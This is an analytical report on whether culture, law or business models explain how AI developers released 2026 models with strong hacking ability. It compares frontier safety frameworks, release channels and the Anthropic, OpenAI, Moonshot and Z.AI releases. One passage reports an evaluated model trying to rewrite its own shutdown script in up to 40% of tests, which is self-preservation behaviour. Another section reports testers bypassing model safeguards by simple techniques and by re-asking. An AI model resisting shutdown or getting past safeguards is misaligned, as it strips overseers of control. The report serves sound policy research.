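# How National and Organizational Cultures Shape AI Developers' Release Decisions

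## What a release norm is and what culture could explain

When a company finishes training an AI model, it has a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to any input. It must then decide who may use the model and in what form. Some developers post the weights online for anyone to download. Others sell access over the internet, admit only customers they have checked, or keep the model for their own staff. A *release norm* is a developer's regular practice, written or unwritten, for when and how to release a model.

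Developers with models of similar ability often follow different release norms, and in 2026 the differences were clear among developers of models that are good at hacking. Culture is one possible explanation. People in some countries may tolerate more risk than people in others, or the staff of one firm may have learned to treat an odd test result as a reason to wait. But firms also differ in the laws they must follow, what they sell and how good their models are, and any of these could produce the same pattern even if their cultures were the same.

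### Release channels

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges release options along six levels, from a system that nobody outside the firm can access to one whose weights, code and training data are all public. Four *release channels* are enough for a study of caution: internal use; vetted access, where only users the developer has approved can use the model; hosted service, where anyone who signs up can use the model but it stays on computers the developer controls; and open weights, where anyone can download, run and modify the model. The channels differ mainly in what the developer can still do after release.

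| Release channel | Monitor use | Change the model | Withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vetted access, on the developer's servers | Yes, apart from shared logins | Yes, for all users at once | Yes, for one user or all |
| Hosted service | Yes, through accounts and requests | Yes, for all users at once | Yes, for one user or all |
| Open weights | No, unless a company hosting the model cooperates | Only by publishing a new version that users may ignore | No |

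*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) uses the term "structured access" for controlled interfaces that let a developer enforce its rules, monitor users and cut off their access. In practice, unapproved people can still get in, and Solaiman points out that a developer cannot fully see whether approved users share a login or a screen. Approval does little to limit access if approved users receive the weights themselves. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, cite Meta's LLaMA 1 release of March 2023 as proof of how hard such restrictions are to enforce. Customers can also override a hosted model's guardrails if the developer lets them fine-tune it, meaning train it further on their own examples, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety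 organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

A developer gives up far more control when it releases open weights. The model runs on somebody else's machine, so the developer does not see the requests, and the filters on its own servers don't apply. Safety training is part of the weights, but Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples was enough to undo it.

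The developer also cannot take the model back once its weights are public. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, counts as a real barrier to casual misusers, but copies on private disks remain. This gives an undecided developer a reason to start closed, even if it expects to publish the weights eventually. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing four sizes over nine months. More recently, Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then offered it as a hosted service, and then published the weights. An observer who saw only one stage of such a release would call the developer cautious if it was the first and open if it was the last.

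Irreversibility also makes the effect of one firm's restraint depend on what other firms release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. After that, the cautious firm's restraint no longer keeps the same capabilities from the public.

### Thresholds and marginal risk

Many developers have written rules for these choices in a *frontier safety framework*, a published policy that ties tests, safeguards and release decisions to *capability thresholds*. These are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires more safeguards or forbids release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats a capability threshold as a condition for going ahead: the model must either be below the threshold or have adequate safeguards. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus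 4 under stricter protections while still working out whether the model had passed the threshold that required them, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) recount in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*.

An *absolute threshold* depends only on what the model can do, as in "no release of a model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent." A *relative threshold* depends on how the model compares with those already available. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, adopted relative thresholds in a policy of 3 December 2026 (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). A model is in tier L1 if it is weaker in a given risk area than the strongest open-weights model, in L2 if it matches or beats that model but not the best closed ones, and in L3 if it matches or beats those too.

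If DeepSeek finishes an L2 model and a rival then releases a stronger one with open weights, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and gets a lighter review, even though neither the model nor its reviewers have changed. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), most frontier safety frameworks rely on some comparison with existing models. A firm can therefore loosen its release practices after its rivals do just by following its own rules, and outsiders could easily mistake this for a change of culture.

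Relative thresholds are based on *marginal risk*, the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with available models and tools. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had tools for that. They considered it considerable for fake sexual images, because users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person. They made the judgement about software flaws in February 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, so it should not be applied to 2026 models.

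The result of a marginal risk assessment depends on the baseline. Williams and colleagues list several baselines in use or under discussion, including human performance, the technology of some past year, the firm's own last model and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reduces the choice to two, a world without modern AI or a world that includes the most dangerous models already released, and finds that developers are inconsistent in saying which they use.

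The choice of baseline affects how much risk can build up over a series of releases. Let $R_0$ be the level of risk before the series, $R_k$ the level after release number $k$, and $\varepsilon$ the increase a developer will accept. A developer with a moving baseline approves a release if $R_k - R_{k-1} \le \varepsilon$, so ten releases can each pass and together raise risk by $10\varepsilon$. A fixed baseline prevents this by requiring $R_k - R_0 \le \varepsilon$, but once rivals' releases have raised risk by $\varepsilon$, a careful developer must hold back even a model that adds almost none. Williams and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI have defended comparison with competitors on roughly these grounds, arguing that strict safeguards on one model achieve little when an equally able model lacks them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that a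 firm's tolerance for risk then depends on what other companies do, when the firm should have fixed it beforehand.

Thresholds also ought to differ by channel. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weights model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because every kind of user gets it at once and the developer cannot shut anyone out. If they are right, two firms with the same attitude to harm should set different thresholds when one hosts its models and the other publishes the weights.

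### Culture, and why a policy is weak evidence of it

*National culture* means the values and expectations widely shared in a country, as distinct from its laws and markets. The best-known attempt to measure it is the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede's set of dimensions. In a country where employees rarely contradict their superiors, for example, a tester's doubts may never reach the person who approves the launch. *Organizational culture* means the assumptions and habits that guide decisions inside a firm. *Safety culture* is the part of organizational culture that concerns risk, problem reporting, and the priority given to safety.

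*Regulatory style* is a national government's habitual way of regulating, whether before or after harm, by negotiation or litigation, and by rule or discretion. Two countries could pass the same statute, and one might send inspectors before a launch while the other left injured parties to sue afterwards. A firm may respond to this habit as much as to the statute's text. Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Open vs. Closed* that pending lawsuits, draft bills and the prospect of future rules had influenced release decisions, as had regulation already in force.

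Edgar Schein, an American organizational psychologist, divided organizational culture into three levels: visible practices, stated values, and underlying assumptions. Visible practices are what a visitor could observe, such as who attends the release meeting and whether anyone there ever opposes a release. Stated values are what the firm says it believes. Underlying assumptions are beliefs so familiar that staff seldom voice them, such as that an ambiguous test result counts as a pass or that a competitor will ship next week anyway. Schein held that these assumptions drive behaviour, and that stated values may match them or may only express what the organization would like to be true.

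A frontier safety framework belongs to the level of stated values, and firms have reasons to publish one that have little to do with their assumptions. Sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish risk thresholds. Bateman and colleagues add that legislators, litigants and campaigners cite these documents, which gives companies a motive to write them for those readers. A company may also publish a policy without changing its practice, which sociologists call *decoupling*. Özcan and colleagues observe that Meta released its most advanced open-weights models without any public assessment against its own framework, which contained no promise to publish one. Meta may well have done the assessment privately, but outsiders cannot tell, which makes it hard to infer a company's culture from its policy.

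Bateman and colleagues report that formal thresholds raised the standing of testing teams inside the laboratories and helped them recruit safety staff. So a policy can change a laboratory's culture, even if it was poor evidence of the culture that produced it. How a firm acts when following its policy would cost it money is better evidence. Liu leaves open whether AI firms will keep their commitments in such cases.

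### Rival explanations

Five other explanations compete with culture. Each predicts divergence among firms, and each suggests an observation that would favour culture over it.

| Explanation | How it produces different release norms | What would favour culture instead |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Rules or likely lawsuits make a channel costly in one country | Firms under the same law still differ, or one firm stays strict where the law is lax |
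| Business model | A firm that sells access loses sales by giving the weights away; a firm that earns its money elsewhere may gain users | Firms with the same source of income differ, or a firm keeps its norm after its income changes |
| Scarce computing power | A firm short of chips cannot serve many users, and with open weights the users supply the machines | The norm survives after chips become plentiful |
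| Distance from the frontier | A trailing model adds less marginal risk and needs the publicity more | The norm survives after the firm catches up or falls behind |
| Beliefs about risk | Firms read uncertain evidence differently | Firms agree on the likely harm and still choose differently |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Anthropic's Claude 4 as a hosted model and Meta's Llama 4 as open weights. Both firms are American, so national law or culture alone cannot explain the difference. Organizational culture might explain it, but so might the firms' business models, since Anthropic sells access to its models and Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising.

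Solaiman's survey of releases from 2018 to 2022 has the same problem. The most open systems came from groups founded on a principle of openness, such as the volunteer research collective EleutherAI. This may reflect their culture, but those groups were also small, and language models with fewer than six billion parameters were generally more open. Founders who value openness may also choose a kind of organization that loses nothing by being open. The business model would then be partly a product of culture, and comparing only organizations with the same business model would understate culture's effect.

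National explanations for release decisions are hard to separate from a developer's distance from the frontier. Chinese developers have become especially important suppliers of open weights, but they also tend to be slightly behind. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best closed models, which have come from American firms, led the best open ones by less than a year. OpenAI's conduct suggests that position matters within a single firm as well. In 2025 it published its first open weights since GPT-2 while keeping its flagship GPT-5 hosted. Culture may influence where a firm draws the line between models it will publish and models it won't, but it can hardly explain why the same firm treats its own models differently.

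Beliefs about risk are the rival explanation hardest to separate from culture. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a field without stable scientific consensus, and Kapoor and colleagues found gaps in the analysis of six of the seven misuse studies they examined. Two conscientious firms could therefore read the same literature and reach different estimates of harm. Those estimates are beliefs, whereas Bateman and colleagues treat a decision-maker's tolerance for risk as a value judgement. If two firms shared their test results and still chose different release channels, values would be the more likely cause. This test is imperfect, because a firm's culture affects which results reach its managers.

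Comparing firms within one country largely holds national law and national culture constant, so differences in their releases could come from organizational culture, business model, chip supply or competitive position. Following one firm across countries largely holds those firm-level factors constant while national law and culture vary. If the firm's releases differ by country, law or regulatory style is the first explanation to consider. If they do not, the firm's own culture might be responsible, or it may be cheaper to ship one product everywhere. The most informative test is to watch what a firm does after its incentives change, for example through a new source of income or a sudden supply of chips, for long enough to rule out inertia. Evidence for national culture would require firms from one country to resemble each other despite having different businesses, and to differ from foreign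 firms with the same incentives.

No single kind of evidence can do all this. Written policies can be used to compare the values developers state, but not to tell whether developers hold those values or state them for public relations. Observed releases show what developers do, but many possible causes are mixed together. Comparing jurisdictions works well for isolating the effect of law when the same firm appears in each. It works poorly for national culture, because law and culture change at the same border. Surveys measure attitudes directly, yet the people who answer them seldom decide when an AI model ships. Studies of organizations can get closest to underlying assumptions, but they usually cover only a handful of firms and are often done after something has gone wrong.

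Formal models and laboratory experiments can test the influence of rivals by varying one competitor's caution while holding everything else fixed, but they use equations or volunteers in place of companies. The historical record covers real companies but cannot show what a developer would have done if its rival had waited. Shared standards are the closest thing to a natural test of whether release norms can converge, although the firms that sign a voluntary standard may be the ones that already agreed with it.

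## What developers' written policies require before release

Most leading developers have written release policies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek all commit to testing models for dangerous abilities before release, and all six policies cover help with chemical or biological weapons. The policies differ on hacking, on whether rivals' models count in setting a threshold, and on whether publishing weights requires stronger evidence than hosting a model. Companies revise these documents often, so each entry in the table applies only to the version and date given.

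| Policy | Risk domains | Threshold | Main tests | Who decides | Separate rule for open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (February 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by the model; automated research | Absolute | Capability tests, explained in risk reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Chemical and biological weapons; hacking; AI self-improvement | Absolute, two levels | Automated tests, then closer study by experts | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | No |
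| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3 (September 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; manipulation; automated AI research; loss of control | Absolute | Early-warning tests, then a written safety case | Internal governance body | No |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (February 2025) | Chemical and biological weapons; hacking | Partly relative | Threat scenarios and expert testing | Senior leaders | No |
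| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Weapons and hacking; loss of control | Absolute, with numerical limits | Benchmarks of refusal and honesty | Unclear; named staff manage each risk | No |
| DeepSeek, AI Systemic Risk Management Policy (December 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; hacking; manipulation; loss of control | Relative tiers, then absolute red lines | Tests of ability, inclination and safeguards | Ethics committee, for weights in the upper two tiers | Yes |

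In 2025 the French developer Mistral signed the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A signatory with a sufficiently capable model must define its own risk tiers, evaluate the model and send its framework to the EU's AI Office. It has to publish only a summary, and only where publication helps manage the risk. Outsiders can therefore find out Mistral's duties under the code more easily than the rules its staff apply.

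### Where the American policies differ

The policies differ most on hacking. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "High" if the model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. A model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at the next level, "Critical", needs them while it is still in development. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, though Anthropic can still choose to test for it and hold a model back.

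Meta's staff write catastrophic threat scenarios, such as an automated break-in to a well-defended corporate network, and then estimate how far a model would help someone carry one out. If the model would uniquely enable the scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk, Meta stops development. If the model gives significant help but does not make the attack possible, Meta keeps it in-house until safeguards reduce the risk. The table calls Meta's threshold partly relative because "uniquely" implies a comparison with whatever else an attacker could use. OpenAI also uses a comparison in biology, but its baseline is the set of tools available in 2021, so a rival's new model does not change it. Separately, some of the policies allow a developer to relax safeguards after a rival releases a comparable model without them.

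xAI's numerical limits are unusual. Its system may answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on subjects such as biological weapons, and may be dishonest in fewer than half the cases on a benchmark called MASK. A number is easier to check than a phrase like "significant help". However, the first limit measures how often the finished system refuses, with its filters running. A model could pass easily and still know everything an attacker wants, and whoever downloaded its weights would have the knowledge without the filters.

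None of the five American policies has a separate set of levels for open weights, though some restrict open release indirectly. Google DeepMind's framework calls for stronger protection against theft of the weights as a model becomes more dangerous, which would be pointless if the company then published them. OpenAI went further than its policy required. Before publishing its open-weights models in August 2025, it fine-tuned one of them for misuse to see how dangerous a hostile user could make it, and concluded that even this version stayed below "High".

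### DeepSeek's policy, step by step

DeepSeek posted its policy, a 12-page summary of an internal framework, in the Transparency Center on its website on the evening of 3 December 2026. The file had disappeared by the next day, according to Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which worked from copies readers had saved and gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have withdrawn the policy, or it may be correcting the text while still applying it.

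DeepSeek's procedure begins with the release channel, and the company assesses open weights separately from the service it offers through its website and API. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that each channel needs its own approval, so permission to host a model does not include permission to release its weights. This resembles the recommendation of Tse and colleagues, who argued that open weights become dangerous at a lower level of ability than hosted models.

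Testers then ask three questions in order, according to Cheng (2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Liu illustrates the second question with deception, since a model may be able to deceive people without being inclined to do so. The answer to the third differs by channel. When DeepSeek hosts the model, testers can count the filters on its servers as safeguards, but every model it means to publish must also be tested without those filters in all four risk domains.

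DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate its model DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and the results came out on 25 November. In one test, according to ChinaTechNews, the model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down 12% of the time with the provider's filters active and 40% of the time without them. A reviewer who saw only the first figure would badly underestimate how often the downloaded model, which runs without those filters, does this.

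DeepSeek then assigns the model a tier of L1, L2 or L3 by comparing it with the strongest open-weights model and the leading closed ones. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company assigns tiers separately in each domain rather than overall. A model with mediocre average scores could therefore be L1 in biology and L3 in manipulation.

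An L1 model can go out in both channels after an ordinary assessment. At L2, DeepSeek must carry out a red-line analysis, which checks the model against fixed descriptions of unacceptable danger that DeepSeek takes from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Cheng lists three further conditions:

- DeepSeek must apply its safeguards strictly and prefer those that still work after release.
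- For open weights, it must complete the tests without filters and consider releasing the model in stages.
- The company's AI ethics committee must give explicit approval.

At L3, DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the red-line analysis finds a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes this margin as "sufficient" and says that DeepSeek must keep traceable written records of it. The restriction applies only to the weights, so DeepSeek could still host an L3 model if it found the remaining risk acceptable. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it does not release the model. According to the news site ifeng Tech, it instead pauses, switches to another version of the model or removes the dangerous ability.

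The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Inviting outside experts is optional. People whose work depends on launches therefore help decide whether they happen, although ChinaTechNews reports that the teams evaluating a model must be organizationally independent of those managing its release. OpenAI's arrangement is no more independent of the company, since its leadership decides, with advice from its safety group.

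### Gaps in the DeepSeek policy

DeepSeek requires red-line analysis only for models at L2 and above. Because the tiers are relative and the red lines are absolute, a model could cross a red line and still be rated too low to require that analysis. Suppose the strongest open-weights model has already crossed a red line in hacking. DeepSeek could then finish a slightly weaker model, rate it L1 and publish it after an ordinary assessment. DeepSeek's general promise not to release a model with unacceptable risk might still prevent the release, but no specific step requires anyone to check whether an L1 model crosses a red line.

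For each identified harm, DeepSeek staff must record the severity, the likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, and the release's marginal and cumulative contributions. Relative thresholds can miss risk that builds up over a series of releases. Recording the cumulative contribution would make that build-up visible inside the company, though it would not change a model's tier.

DeepSeek does not quantify the L3 margin. ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis. This is a serious weakness because the margin is all that separates a forbidden L3 release from a permitted one. Two careful committees could disagree about the same test results, and nobody outside would know how close the decision had been.

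The policy's three layers of safeguards also protect open-weight models less than they appear to. Two of the layers, safety training and server filters, offer little protection once the weights are public. The third consists of documentation, a licence and terms of acceptable use. DeepSeek releases its weights mainly under the MIT licence, according to ChinaTechNews, and that licence allows almost any use. Unless DeepSeek changes the licence, its terms of use can bind customers of the hosted service but will do little to restrict people who have downloaded the model.

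The choice of risk domains is another reason for caution about national explanations, because DeepSeek's list would be hard to identify as Chinese. Its four domains are nearly the same as those in the European code that Mistral signed, and "systemic risk" is an EU legal term. DeepSeek may have written the policy partly with European regulators in mind, or it may have taken the list from the Chinese framework that supplied its red lines.

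### One model under four policies

Suppose a developer finishes a model that is better at hacking than any open-weights model but worse than the best closed ones. It can find and exploit flaws in widely used business software with little human help. It is weaker than existing open models in biology, manipulation and autonomy.

Under DeepSeek's policy, the model is rated L2 for hacking and L1 for everything else. DeepSeek can host it with filters and monitoring. The company can also publish the weights if the red-line analysis and the tests without filters go well and the committee approves. The policy suggests a staged release, perhaps starting with the hosted service, but only requires DeepSeek to consider one.

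OpenAI would rate the model "High", whatever its rank, because it can automatically find and exploit practically important flaws. OpenAI would therefore need adequate safeguards before deploying it. For a hosted model, these could include monitoring accounts and blocking suspicious requests. If OpenAI published the weights, it could not apply either safeguard to copies run by others, so it would have to show that the model was safe enough without them. OpenAI would probably offer a hosted service or limit access to vetted users instead.

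Under Meta's policy, whether a model can be released depends on how much it would help attackers in the company's threat scenarios. A model weaker than existing closed models probably does not *uniquely* enable an attack, so Meta can continue developing it. If Meta's testers find that the model gives attackers significant help, the company must keep it in-house until safeguards reduce the risk. If they find only moderate help, Meta can release it, including with open weights. Two reasonable teams might well disagree about whether the help is significant or moderate.

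The thresholds in Anthropic's policy do not cover hacking, so the company could offer the model to everyone or only to vetted customers without breaking a written rule. It probably would not publish the weights, but its business of selling access explains that at least as well as its safety policy does.

So for the same model, DeepSeek could release the weights, OpenAI could offer only a restricted service, Meta could keep it in the laboratory, and Anthropic could leave the decision to its management. Which developer is more cautious can change with the model, however. Suppose the model can only help a skilled person exploit flaws that are already public, but its rank stays the same. OpenAI could now rate it below "High" and release it without the extra safeguards, while DeepSeek would still treat it as L2 and send it to the committee. OpenAI's absolute threshold is stricter when the whole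 field has become dangerous, but DeepSeek's relative threshold can be stricter when even the best open model is fairly harmless.

DeepSeek's result also depends on which closed models it is compared with. Liu describes the upper reference as frontier models in controlled channels, whereas ChinaTechNews describes it as leading closed models available through a programming interface. The difference matters if the model best at hacking is open only to vetted users. If DeepSeek counts that model, the upper limit of L2 rises, and fewer of DeepSeek's own models fall under L3, which bars open weights. A rival's decision to restrict its strongest model would then make it easier for DeepSeek to publish a slightly weaker one, which could fall under L3 if the rival's model were left out.

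### Missing documents and missing practice

Written policies are less common outside this group of developers. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision, found a documented safety framework for only one of the five agents whose developers were incorporated in China. The sample is small, and the index cautions that firms may have safety practices they have not documented publicly.

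DeepSeek's December policy was the first public disclosure of an ethics committee that the company had already set up. A researcher who had searched for one a week earlier would have found nothing and might have concluded that DeepSeek had no internal review. Counts of published frameworks therefore measure what firms disclose, and firms in different countries face different pressure to disclose.

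A published rule does not necessarily describe what staff do. Decisions that require a company to give something up are better evidence, and Liu reports two: OpenAI paused internal model training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to gain time for safeguards. Both reports come from the companies' own announcements and concern training, not release.

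DeepSeek promises that the model card published with each release will confirm that the assessment took place, name the risk domains covered, and summarize the results and the reasons for the decision. This gives outsiders one way to check its conduct. If DeepSeek publishes the weights of an L2 model without such a statement, its policy has been decoupled from practice. Including the statement would show that DeepSeek followed the reporting rule, but not whether its committee was ever willing to refuse a release.

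## How different firms released models with similar hacking ability in 2026

Between April and August 2026, four developers announced models that were unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Anthropic and OpenAI, both American, kept the weights private and gave their least restricted hacking tools only to users they had vetted. Moonshot AI and Z.AI, both Chinese, published their weights. The Chinese models were weaker, and firms within each country also disagree about when to publish weights, so nationality may not explain the difference.

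| Model | Announced | First channel | What the general public got | Safety reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 7 April | Vetted access | Fable 5, a hosted version with filters, on 9 June | Attackers could misuse its hacking ability |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber (OpenAI) | 7 May | Vetted access | GPT-5.5, hosted with filters, since late April | OpenAI must know who is using it and on which systems |
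| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 16 July | Hosted service | Open weights, due by 27 July | None reported |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.AI) | 14 August | Vetted access for the most sensitive functions | Open weights on 25 August | Time to test and strengthen safeguards |

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, after a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage the company's own systems. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not offer the model to the general public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the main reason was the model's hacking skill, which included finding and exploiting unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for hacking, and a footnote in the card confirms that the policy did not require the decision, so the company's managers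 made it at their own discretion.

Anthropic released the model to 12 launch partners, including itself, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, according to its *Claude Project Glasswing*. They could use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, so it gave up money as well as sales. The company also got a great deal of attention, and outsiders can't tell how much that influenced its decision.

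Nine weeks later Anthropic released a public version, Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. When a Fable 5 user asks for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry, the service passes the request to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The public version is less capable only on requests that the filters catch, so its safety depends on how well the filters work. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company released Fable 5 because it had become more confident in these guardrails.

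Anthropic has kept the same split in later models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organizations can use Mythos 5.2, while everyone else gets Fable 5.2. Access has become easier, since security teams can now apply for it. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), down from $25 for Mythos Preview.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public first and then loosened its restrictions for selected users. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Ordinary users get the standard filters. Defenders who pass an identity check can join Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which the model refuses less often. A smaller group of people who protect critical infrastructure can use GPT-5.5-Cyber.

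OpenAI illustrates the levels with a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. The ordinary version refuses to write a demonstration attack, but the Trusted Access version writes one. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber will run the attack on a live server when asked. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so the levels restrict permission to use abilities that GPT-5.5 already had.

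GPT-5.5 was also roughly as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had just withheld. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 later also completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. With only ten attempts each, two models that both succeed about half the time would differ by three or more successes in roughly a quarter of comparisons.

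For several weeks in spring 2026, OpenAI offered ordinary users a filtered model about as strong on this test as the one Anthropic offered only to vetted partners. Both firms are American and sell access to their models, so neither national culture nor business model explains why Anthropic waited. Anthropic may have tolerated less risk or may not have had good enough filters ready. Penn's account fits both explanations, because a firm that insists on better filters before launch is also being cautious. By June the two firms had nearly the same arrangement, with a filtered model for the public and a less filtered one for vetted users.

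### Moonshot and Z.AI

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), released the results of a joint test. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attacking simulated networks or trying to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Moonshot could still have put stronger filters on its own service, but not on downloaded copies.

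Z.AI was more openly worried about GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on 14 August, it warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks to do more testing and strengthen controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. In the meantime, Z.AI limited the most sensitive functions to selected partners and verified users. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that, as far as Wagner knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release.

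Z.AI released the weights on 25 August, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. It had therefore waited 11 days, the same gap that Moonshot had planned between Kimi K3's launch and the deadline for its weights. If Wagner is right, Moonshot did not publicly give safety as its reason. An outsider could not tell from the dates alone which firm was holding its model back as a precaution. A gap like this also has commercial value, because nobody else can host the model until the weights are published. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Z.AI sold access to GLM-5.3 through subscriptions and an API before it published the weights.

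The safeguards that resulted from the delay seem to have been weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They published this through Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI and benefits if customers distrust open weights. But government testers at AISI had much the same experience with earlier Chinese models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely hindered the testers, who asked again a few times when DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a task.

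Z.AI also acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the public weights. The delay probably did more to give defenders a head start than to make the model safe. By the launch, Z.AI had listed 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, and 11 days may have been enough to fix some of them. Anthropic's partners got a much longer head start, because as of December ordinary users still can't get Mythos without its filters.

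### How closely the models matched

The four models were not equally dangerous, so their releases are not good evidence of culture's effect. No test in the table covers all four, and the tests that cover some of them show large differences between models.

| Model | ExploitBench score | "The Last Ones": completed attempts | Average steps reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | Not reported | 3 of 10 | 22 |
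| Mythos Preview, later version | Not reported | 6 of 10 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | Not reported | 3 of 10 | Not reported |
| Mythos 5 | 78.0% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | Not reported | Not reported |

ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns partial credit for each stage of turning a flaw into an attack, and in the most serious stage it can run any code on the target. Kimi K3 never reached that stage. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, according to UK AISI and CAISI. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an average score of 76.2% for the top American models. On "The Last Ones", the leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, 11.5 steps further than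 Kimi K3.

The evaluators called these results preliminary. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, they ran only some of their tests, and their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' external filters to measure full ability. That makes sense for comparing the models themselves, but the filters stay on for members of the public who use the hosted American models, so an anonymous attacker might get more help from a weaker model with open weights than from a stronger one that refuses.

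GLM-5.3 came closer to the American models, but how close depends on the test. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm known flaws in source code. KrASIA compares this with 83.8% for Mythos 5 but notes that Mythos 5 was far ahead at building working attacks. In a timed test of that skill, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247.

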